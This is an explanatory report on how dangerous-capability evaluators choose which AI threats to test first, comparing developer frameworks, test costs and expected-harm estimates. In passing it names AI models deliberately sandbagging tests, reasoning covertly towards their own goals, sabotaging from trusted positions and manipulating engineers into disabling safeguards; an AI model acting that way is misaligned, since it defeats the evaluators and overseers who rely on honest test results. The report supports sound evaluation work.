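# Choosing which dangerous AI capabilities to evaluate first when resources are limited

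## What an evaluator has to choose between

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. Evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an independent organisation, test new models for such capabilities, usually before release. They have limited staff, computing power and time with the model, so they cannot test for everything and need a way to decide which threats to examine first.

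Suppose a developer lends a new model to a small outside team for three weeks. The team wants to know whether the model could carry out cyber attacks, help someone make a biological weapon, automate AI research, operate without human direction, or manipulate people on a large scale. Developers and institutes publish similar lists. The team has good tests for two of these threats, a rough test for a third, and none for the other two. Properly running even the tests it has would take five weeks, so it has to leave something out.

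### From a threat to a list of tests

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls even an impressive skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply centrifuges, so its explanation helps a novice little but may be more useful to a state that already has the facilities. An evaluator therefore has to specify which actor they have in mind and what currently stops that actor.

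A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular actor, or the AI model itself, could turn a capability into harm. Evaluators can derive tests from it, as a harmless example shows. Suppose staff at a music school fear that a pupil with no training will win the school's composition prize with an AI model's help. The actor is a beginner with a laptop and a free weekend. The steps are to read the rules, compose three minutes of music for string quartet, write it in notation that players can follow, find four players, and answer the jury's questions about the piece.

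A beginner can already read the rules, so the school doesn't need to test that step. Finding four willing players depends more on the pupil's friends than on any software, so that step stays in the threat model as a barrier but needs no test of the AI. The school can test composing and notation on the model alone, by asking it for twenty quartets and having a musician count the unplayable bars. To test the interview, it needs to put real beginners in front of a real jury, some with the model's help and some without. If every beginner fails the interview whatever the model wrote, the interview is the bottleneck, and the school would learn very little about its prize from another test of composing.

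The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among large AI developers, describes much the same process for serious threats. Experts in the field write scenarios and identify the bottlenecks, and evaluators build tests around those bottlenecks. The weakness of this process is that if the experts choose the wrong bottleneck, a model can fail the test and still help an attacker in a way nobody examined.

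Comparing beginners who have the model with beginners who don't measures uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance on a harmful task or a safe equivalent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports such a comparison for biology questions and coding problems that people solve at a computer. Access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about four.

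Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. A model that refuses a question or lacks a tool it needs will score low for reasons that a determined attacker might remove, so some developers keep versions with fewer refusals purely for testing. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance by a developer, at which it must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold for cyber attack very high. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by devising and executing a novel attack on hardened targets when given only the goal. In August 2026 the company wrote that early results for its GPT-6 Astra model were strong enough that it could not rule this level out. This is a weaker claim than saying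 the model had crossed the threshold, and it is much easier to support with a test.

### Kinds of test and what they consume

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for misuse: automated assessments, probing by experts and trials with human participants. Automated assessments range from a list of questions to a simulated company, and their costs differ so much that it makes sense to split them into separate categories.

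Question sets are the cheapest to run. For the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, PhD-level virologists wrote 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Once the questions exist, a program can put them to the model and mark the answers within hours, with almost no supervision. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of how language models apply rules, made 16,564 calls to mostly small models for $5.35. Calls to frontier models cost far more, but almost any evaluator can still afford to run a few hundred questions. Writing the questions is the main expense. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimates that the virology set cost about $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

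In an agent task, the model uses tools over many steps to do something like repair a program or break into a practice server, and a script usually checks the outcome. Engineers have to build the environment and read the logs, runs take hours or days, and computing becomes a serious expense. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, reports a cost of $125,606 for 3,069 runs across nine models, or about $41 a run. Failed runs accounted for 61.8% of the money and cost about twice as much each as successful ones. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability will probably spend most of the budget on failed runs.

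Running each task only once also gives weak evidence. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a case in which agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in all eight runs. The same article estimates that one public comparison of agents, with 21,730 runs, cost about $40,000, and that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Evaluators can often cut a question set to a hundredth of its size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but with agent tasks the saving is at most about three and a half times.

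A cyber range is a simulated company network for the model to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest one, Zero Energy. It worked with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Running the test cost much less than building it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. At that price, the model's twelve runs would cost roughly $2,000.

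Expert probing, often called red-teaming, requires far more spending on people than on computing. Specialists question the model for days, push it towards the difficult steps of a threat model and judge whether its advice would work. The Frontier Model Forum says assessments that combine this manual work with automated tests and expert review take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Evaluators seldom publish prices. The nearest indication comes from *PentestJudge* (2025), which compared models with human experts at grading records of attempted break-ins. A small model graded each record for $0.82, 1/115 of what a human cost, which implies about $94 of expert time per record, not counting the work of devising the attempt.

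Evaluators can also run trials with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people given language models as well as the internet finished the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 given the internet alone, so the large uplift that novices show at a computer did not carry over to completing the laboratory work. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. Computing was a trivial part of that, since no participant used more than 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) of model text. Calendar time was the harder constraint, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the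 eight weeks were up.

This ranking from cheapest to most expensive applies to the cost of testing one more model. The ranking by building cost is different, since the $1.9 million trial cost less than LAB-Bench, which is largely a list of questions. METR adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that including another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, calling such studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggesting running them periodically to gauge the general level of risk, instead of for every release.

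### Computing, staff and access

Evaluators can relieve a shortage of computing power fairly directly by spending money, though the sums are large. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, puts thorough testing of AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year. The price of reaching any given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold annually. An evaluator who waited a year could therefore run the test cheaply, but by then many more people could afford the capability too, and the warning would be much less useful.

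Skilled staff are hard to find. METR argues that cost is a smaller barrier to human trials than people assume, and that the difficulty lies in assembling an excellent team. The team has to work out how novices learn to get good answers from a new model, and search hundreds of pages for places where the model's advice was wrong. Staff also cannot move freely between threats, since a network engineer, for example, is not qualified to write virology questions.

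The developer decides how much access an evaluator gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model itself, information about the model, and the time allowed, and finds that outside evaluators often get little of each. Which version of the model a team receives matters as much as how many days it has to test it. A team that receives only the public version, with its safeguards on, measures the model's refusals along with its ability.

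Zero Energy shows that easing one resource limit does little to ease the others. AISI tested the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. Ten times the computing budget would have allowed more runs in those four days, but on the same network. More engineers could have built a second network, but there would have been no extra days to run the model on it. Three more months of access would have done little for a team that had no network.

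Evaluators can partly substitute one resource for another. *PentestJudge* uses computing in place of staff, with some loss of accuracy. Its $0.82 grader scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the experts. A team that prepares its tests before the model arrives also gets more out of each day of access. But neither method gives a team specialist expertise it lacks, such as in virology.

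### What a failed test leaves open

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can give a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because a model that fails a task may succeed under other conditions. In the paper's main example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one test, which would have looked like a comfortable margin of safety. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

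Something similar happened in 2026. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could attack a range of real targets but recorded no successful attack on fully hardened ones. In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into AISI's own hardened network in all eleven runs that finished. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed, and a set-up error at AISI gave the models extra starting access. Still, anyone who had taken the September result as the limit of the model's abilities would have had to revise that view within three months.

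Sources disagree about how strongly a model's failure on a test suggests that it lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart hold that failure is not strong evidence, because there is no principled way to know when elicitation is complete. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that if a novice performs well below expert level with the model's help, this is evidence that a bottleneck remains. Both can be right about different threats. For misuse, the evaluator only has to elicit as much from the model as a plausible attacker would, which is achievable when the attacker is an amateur. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit, or might deliberately hold back during the test.

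Trials with people can fail to detect large effects. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group to finish the core sequence, but only 6.6% did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their later pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but it did not rule out substantial uplift.

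Suppose the team with three weeks asks a few hundred biology questions of a version of the model that refuses half of them, and never tests for manipulation. It could truthfully report "no evidence of dangerous capability" for both threats. A reader can tell an untested threat from a badly tested one only if the team states which version it tested, with what tools, for how long and against which threat model. Two careful tests and three entries marked "not tested" may well inform that reader better than thin coverage of all five threats.

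### Three decisions with different deadlines

People often use "prioritisation" for three separate decisions: which threat to study, which test to build, and which test to run on the current model. Choosing a threat to study depends on how harm might come about, and it commits specialists for years. Building a test takes months (AISI spent five on Zero Energy), so the builders have to guess how capable models will be when they finish. Choosing which test to run takes days, and the choice is limited to tests that already exist.

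A threat can deserve urgent study even when the available test is not worth running on the current model. Biological weapons may deserve more study than any other threat, but an eight-week laboratory trial is the wrong thing to start if the model will be released in three weeks. Cyber attack may be just as pressing, but running Zero Energy on a stronger successor to GPT-6.2 Astra would probably show little except that the model succeeds again. Staff would be better used building a harder network, although it will not be ready in time to test this model.

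By the time the developer hands over the model, the small team has only the last of these decisions left to make. If it has no test for manipulation, that is because it assigned its engineers to other work in the spring, and three weeks in the autumn is not enough time to build a good one.

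## The criteria that developers and institutes use

A small outside team rarely draws up its list of threats from scratch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute have all published lists, usually with some explanation of how threats qualify, and the European Union has published one too. The criteria look similar but lead to different decisions about particular threats. It helps to compare them on the same three cases: biological weapons, manipulation of the public, and fraud at scale, in which criminals use a model to run convincing scams on huge numbers of people at once.

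### OpenAI's five conditions

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk from it meets all five of these conditions:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the path could end in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
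- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, at that scale, for that cost or with that kind of attacker. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three categories met these conditions in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI tests for these tracked capabilities at every major release and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. It also keeps a list of research categories that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the conditions: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI works on threat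 models and tests for these categories but doesn't routinely test for them in the same way.

Biological weapons meet the conditions fairly easily. OpenAI has tests for five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. The threat counts as "net new" even though experts could already make such weapons, because the condition also covers a new kind of attacker, and the fear is that novices could make them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift for novices in mid-2025. That result is evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold, but it isn't a reason to take the threat off the list.

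Manipulation is harder to judge against these conditions. It is easy to describe a path to harm, such as a campaign that uses a model to hold private conversations with a million voters, and researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind. But to judge severity, OpenAI would have to express the harm from a manipulated election in deaths or dollars, and it gives no method for this. Manipulation may or may not meet the last condition, because an election result is very hard to reverse, while a slow drift in public opinion leaves time to respond.

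A large fall in the cost of committing fraud would count as new under OpenAI's wording, even though fraud is an old crime. Many gangs using the same model could conceivably cause losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. Fraud probably doesn't meet the last condition, because the losses build up over months, which gives banks and police time to react. This is only an interpretation of the rule, since OpenAI puts fraud on neither list.

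The five conditions appear to be OpenAI's latest published rule, though perhaps not for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building. OpenAI still used the framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. In August it had said only that it could not rule that level out. Late in September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers protections at each stage of a model's life: containment during research, monitoring while staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse after release. It organises safeguards, so a team choosing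 between biology and cyber attack would still need the conditions of April 2025.

### Karnofsky's criteria

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a different set of five criteria. He was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His paper is about if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready. He uses "tripwire" for what developers call a capability threshold.

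Like OpenAI, he asks for a plausible threat model. He also looks for threats that are hard to protect against. If an easy measure would remove most of the risk, a developer should take it as soon as the risk looks at all likely, and does not need an elaborate commitment or the tests that go with it. His examples of hard protections are making a model refuse reliably, stopping well-resourced thieves from copying it, and making sure that it is not pursuing dangerous goals of its own.

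Under Karnofsky's damage criterion, a threat qualifies if it carries a "nontrivial" chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" chance of one costing more than $10 billion. Unlike OpenAI, he counts a smaller catastrophe if it is more likely. He gives no probabilities, but if, for example, "nontrivial" meant 1% and "substantial" meant 10%, the minimum expected damage would be $1 billion in both cases.

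His other two criteria are that the capability is described precisely enough to guide the design of a limit test, the hardest practicable test of it, and that it might emerge relatively soon. For the second, he mostly considers abilities that some humans already have and that a model could use through a computer, as a remote employee would. He also leaves out some capabilities because another on his list would give early warning of them.

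Biological weapons easily meet the damage thresholds, since estimates of the economic cost of COVID-19 run to trillions of dollars. Karnofsky gives fraud as an example of a risk that would be excluded. Early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, including detection with the same kind of AI, which would limit fraud before the damage became too great. He presents this as a guess about how fast institutions adapt. Meta's safety framework, by contrast, included widespread economic damage from "scaled long-form fraud and scams" among the catastrophic outcomes the company must prevent.

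Karnofsky keeps persuasion in, although he concedes that its damage is hard to put in dollars. He considers the harm "at least plausibly sufficient" for inclusion. He focuses on a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion, partly because this can be tested. Researchers already have estimates of what it costs to change a vote through television advertising or canvassing. An expert could design a campaign around an AI model, try it on randomly assigned volunteers, and compare its cost per changed vote with those estimates.

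He calls all of this a sketch. He and his collaborators roughly estimated the damage from each threat, with and without strong protections, but the paper does not include the detailed analyses. He suggests formally listing and prioritising all plausible threats as future work.

### Lists with other purposes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which appears to date from 2025, gives three factors for choosing research areas: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI especially worsens it, and whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to work on solutions. A company would have no reason to consider the third factor. The agenda sets no figure for deaths or financial losses. Using these factors, the institute chose six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science (which includes chemical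 and biological risks), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

All three test cases are on this list. For crime, the AI Security Institute works with the Home Office and the police on threat models, and it has asked various models a large set of questions about committing crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. The test uses single written questions and records only whether the model complies, so it is weak evidence of how much money a gang could make with the model's help. For manipulation, the institute mostly runs laboratory studies with people. In one game, a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player may be a person or a chatbot, and may have instructions to lie.

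Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a much higher bar. It focuses on the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds covers helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers helping well-resourced teams to make novel ones. A third covers AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage from a trusted position, and a fourth covers the automation of research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. None of these four covers manipulating or defrauding the public. A threat missing from these thresholds may still get some attention elsewhere in the company, because Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and handles wider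 legal duties in separate documents.

Google DeepMind's framework had the widest coverage of the twelve companies' policies that the research organisation SaferAI reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It covered cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that reason covertly towards their own goals, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those words, so an outsider can see what is on the list but would struggle to work out whether a new threat belonged there.

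The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it have to assess four risks regardless of their own criteria: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They also have to search for other systemic risks that their model might create, such as risks to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Fraud is not one of the four, so developers would have to assess it only if that search identified it as a systemic risk.

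| Rule | Size of harm | Biological weapons | Manipulation | Fraud at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tracked | Dropped | Not listed |
| Karnofsky, 2024 | Nontrivial chance of $100 billion, or substantial chance of $10 billion | In | In, as cheaper professional persuasion | Out |
| AI Security Institute, about 2025 | Severe and widespread, or a threat to national security | In | In | In |
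| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential, or destabilising to global systems | In, with two thresholds | Not in the four thresholds above | Not in the four thresholds above |
| Google DeepMind, as reviewed by Stelling and colleagues | "Severe", undefined | In | In | Not a listed domain |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Systemic | On the fixed list | On the fixed list | Only through the developer's own search |

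Biological weapons qualify under every rule, so a team can choose them with little help from the criteria. The rules matter for the other two cases, where much of the disagreement comes from the lists' different purposes. A developer adds a threat to its list when it is prepared to hold back a product over it. The UK institute can add one because the Home Office would like to know more about it. Fraud, for example, may be a poor reason to delay a model but still a good subject for a government study. An evaluator who borrows a list should therefore check what it was meant for.

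### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, it introduced the five conditions and dropped persuasion entirely, without keeping it as a research category. It also split up model autonomy, making self-improvement a tracked category and the other parts research categories.

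OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI would also continue to study how persuasive its models were, but it no longer committed to measuring persuasion at each major release against a threshold with consequences attached.

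OpenAI said that persuasion fell outside the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". If the first reason is right, testing for persuasion isn't urgent. The second may justify taking persuasion out of a policy about holding back models, but it is a weak argument for measuring it less. Election officials and legislators would still need to know how persuasive the models are, and the developer is well placed to find out.

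Persuasion returned as a category on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", the same four risks as the EU's fixed list. Manipulation here includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI still bases its own approach to the gravest risks on the older framework, which leaves persuasion out.

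The newer policy has a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. The financial threshold is over a hundred times lower than the April 2025 figure. This probably doesn't explain why manipulation came back, because the harm from a distorted election is hard to express in money at either threshold. OpenAI's own conditions had not changed. Manipulation more likely came back because the EU put it on a list and OpenAI wrote a document to comply with that list.

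Manipulation has also returned with less developed criteria than the other three risks. For those three, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm, and divides each risk into tiers that describe what a model can do. It has no such tiers for manipulation yet, and calls its approach exploratory. It believes that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing models beforehand.

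A good argument for this view is that an influence operation is a pattern in how people use a model. A paragraph in favour of lower taxes is harmless when one person posts it, but part of a covert campaign when ten thousand fake accounts do. A tester who sees only the paragraph can't tell these cases apart, while a company that sees the accounts and the requests has a better chance.

Monitoring has gaps too. It starts after release, covers only the traffic the developer can see, and stops working if somebody steals the model and runs it elsewhere. It is also poorly suited to measuring whether a new model persuades people more cheaply than the last one. Karnofsky's experiment would measure this before release and at modest cost. OpenAI's argument for monitoring is convincing, but it is less convincing as a case against testing because the two methods measure different things.

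Only the developer, or someone it authorizes, can monitor how its customers use a model. If monitoring is the best way to deal with manipulation, an outside team with three weeks of access to the model and no view of customer traffic should spend its time on something else.

### Lists without an order

Under OpenAI's rule, a threat must meet all five conditions to be tracked. This determines which threats are on the list, but not which to evaluate first. Suppose one threat could kill ten thousand people and another could kill ten million, and both meet all five conditions. OpenAI would track both, and the rule would not help an evaluator who could fund only one new test choose between them.

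Under a rule like this, strength on one condition also can't make up for weakness on another. A threat that barely meets all five conditions gets regular testing, while a far more severe one that is slightly too hard to measure does not. Some conditions arguably should be strict requirements, since there is no point in testing for a harm that has no conceivable way of happening. But severity, novelty and measurability come in degrees, and reducing each to pass or fail discards most of what an evaluator knows about it.

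In practice, developers decide the order by other reasoning, which they usually give in a footnote or a sentence beside a table. OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological threats could do more damage. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI also uses the biological results as a proxy for the combined biological and chemical category when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold. This saves a good deal of testing but risks missing a model that is unusually good at chemistry.

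OpenAI puts biological tests ahead of nuclear ones, despite the severity of the nuclear threat, because of the obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. It argues that a working weapon takes a great deal of expertise and information, much of it classified, as well as fissile material and specialised equipment that a language model can't supply. OpenAI adds that a company can't fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It still plans to work on threat models for nuclear and radiological weapons and to consult national security officials about how to assess the risk.

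The need for fissile material makes a nuclear attack with AI's help less likely, which is a reason for any evaluator to give it lower priority. The classification of nuclear information makes the threat hard for a private company to test, but it doesn't make an attack by a state with cleared scientists less likely. Classification is therefore a reason to give the work to a government, which could still put the threat near the top of its list.

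Of all the fields in which automated research might be dangerous, Anthropic tests AI research first, because it probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is "more tractable to assess" than the others. Anthropic adds that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. Karnofsky also started with AI research, and gave the further reason that developers are especially likely to train their models for it, so dangerous ability may show up there before it does in robotics or surveillance. Severity, physical obstacles, ease of testing and early warning are all sensible criteria, but the developers apply them one at a time, to particular pairs of threats, and never say how much each should count when the criteria conflict.

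Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four kinds of risk, and most did not explain why they prioritized some risks or excluded others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing criteria for including a risk, but neither explained how the excluded risks failed to meet those criteria.

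Companies scored from 0 to 75% on giving priority to the most severe and probable risks. Cohere scored highest on this criterion but lowest overall. It rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high. Nvidia multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a single score, but does not seem to connect the result to any particular threat scenario. No company published probability or severity scores for its threat models, so outsiders cannot check whether a company gives priority to the threats it believes are worst.

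The review by Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies promise in these frameworks, and a company might rank threats carefully in private and publish nothing about it. The marks also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The review also used an older version of Anthropic's policy. But someone who wants to borrow a ranking has to work from the public frameworks, and the review shows fairly clearly that these contain several lists of threats and very little guidance on how to order them.

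### Whether a threat has to be measurable

"Measurable" is the most open to objection of OpenAI's five conditions, because a threat's danger does not depend on whether anyone has a test for it. Tests exist largely where someone has already paid for them, as with the costly biology question sets. If an evaluator prefers measurable threats, those threats get more staff and better tests, which make them even easier to measure the following year, while neglected threats remain hard to measure because nobody works on them.

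OpenAI's wording partly addresses this, because it requires only that the company "can construct or adopt" tests, so a threat can meet the condition before any test exists. But whether someone can construct a test still depends on money and expertise, and companies do cite immature methods as a reason to leave threats out. Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because, it says, research into the likelihood of such harms lacks mature methods. Cohere may be right about the research, but the threats could still be large or small.

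Even Karnofsky's decision to keep persuasion has this problem to some degree. He picked the version that researchers can test, cheaper political persuasion, and hoped it would also give warning of more extreme abilities, such as talking a company's employees into switching off its safeguards. It might, but a model's skill at slightly shifting undecided voters' views may be weak evidence of whether it could manipulate one engineer over several weeks. An evaluator who runs only the voter experiment could end up more confident than the result justifies.

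The reply to the objection is that a threshold nobody can measure is useless. If no test can show whether a model has reached the threshold, the promised safeguards never take effect, or take effect only when the company's leaders feel uneasy enough. Karnofsky makes a similar point about early company policies, whose vague thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation about how to test for them. Commercial developers will often prefer the more convenient interpretation, so a precise, measurable threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold them to.

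This reply is right as a rule for thresholds, but evaluators also have to choose which tests to run and which threats to study. Measurability must also count when a team picks a test for the current model. When it picks a threat to study over the next few years, the lack of a good test is often a reason to start. OpenAI applies this logic to autonomous replication, one of its research categories. It invests in threat models and tests for this capability because it hopes to track it later. In 2025 it could have made persuasion a research category too, and kept building tests without committing to delay a model over the results.

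Not every commitment needs a precise measurement to trigger it. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence that it had. This puts the burden on the developer to show that the model is safe. The developer still needs tests to rule out a crossing, and if it took this approach to every hard-to-measure threat, it would end up restricting every model it made. The approach therefore suits a short list of very severe threats.

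Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is more promising. It depends partly on capability, since the model needs some capacity to act on its own and to deceive, but also on how heavily people rely on the model and how much access it has to sensitive systems. A company can check both reliance and access in its own records. A developer could set a similar threshold for manipulation. For example, it might commit to extra safeguards once a certain number of people talk to a model about politics every day, and it could estimate that number without first working out how persuasive the model is.

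## Ranking threats by expected harm

Unlike OpenAI's five conditions, expected harm gives evaluators a way to rank threats. It is the probability of each possible harmful event multiplied by how much harm the event would do, summed over all the events. Evaluators mainly need to estimate how much expected harm an AI model adds, since epidemics and fraud existed long before AI.

### The formula

For one threat model over one year, the calculation is:

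Added harm = N × p × (s₁ − s₀) × D

- N is the number of capable actors, meaning people or groups with the basic skills, money and equipment to make an attempt.
- p is the probability that each of them tries in a given year.
- s₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and s₁ is the chance with it. The difference is the change due to the model.
- D is the average damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money.

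In a hypothetical case, 10,000 actors could attempt an attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, so there is one attempt a year on average. If the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 5% and a successful attack costs $4 billion, the added expected harm is 1 × 0.03 × $4 billion, or $120 million a year.

In this version the model changes only the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and attacks on more valuable and better defended targets. If the model in the example also doubled the number of attempts and raised the damage to $6 billion, the harm with the model would be 2 × 0.05 × $6 billion, or $600 million a year, compared with $80 million without it. The added harm is $520 million, more than four times the first answer. Where a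 model might attract new attackers, it is safer to calculate the total harm with and without the model and subtract.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a detailed calculation of this kind, published for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Righetti's threat model is a single attacker, or a very small group, who starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. He splits the formula into six factors: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would get past the police and other obstacles, how often such people would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He estimates these separately for laboratory biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else.

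Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%, and that it also helps with planning. The number of people able to carry out the attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, largely because most of the people who gain the ability are graduates, whom Righetti considers less likely to try than laboratory biologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

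### An epidemic in numbers

Evaluators can also ask experts for the yearly probability of the whole event, which combines N, p and s in one number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000), since the forecast only counts epidemics with over 100,000 deaths.

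The answer depends heavily on D. Righetti assumes that epidemics killing at least 10,000 people kill 2.5 million on average, in which case the same 1.2 percentage points give 30,000 expected deaths a year.

The estimate is even more sensitive to the choice of expert. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists a similar question, although their definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more. If AI multiplied each of these risks by five, as the median expert in the earlier survey estimated, the expected added deaths per year would be 20 at the lower quartile, 1,200 at the median and 4,000 at the upper quartile. Even within the middle half of the group, the estimate varies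 by a factor of 200.

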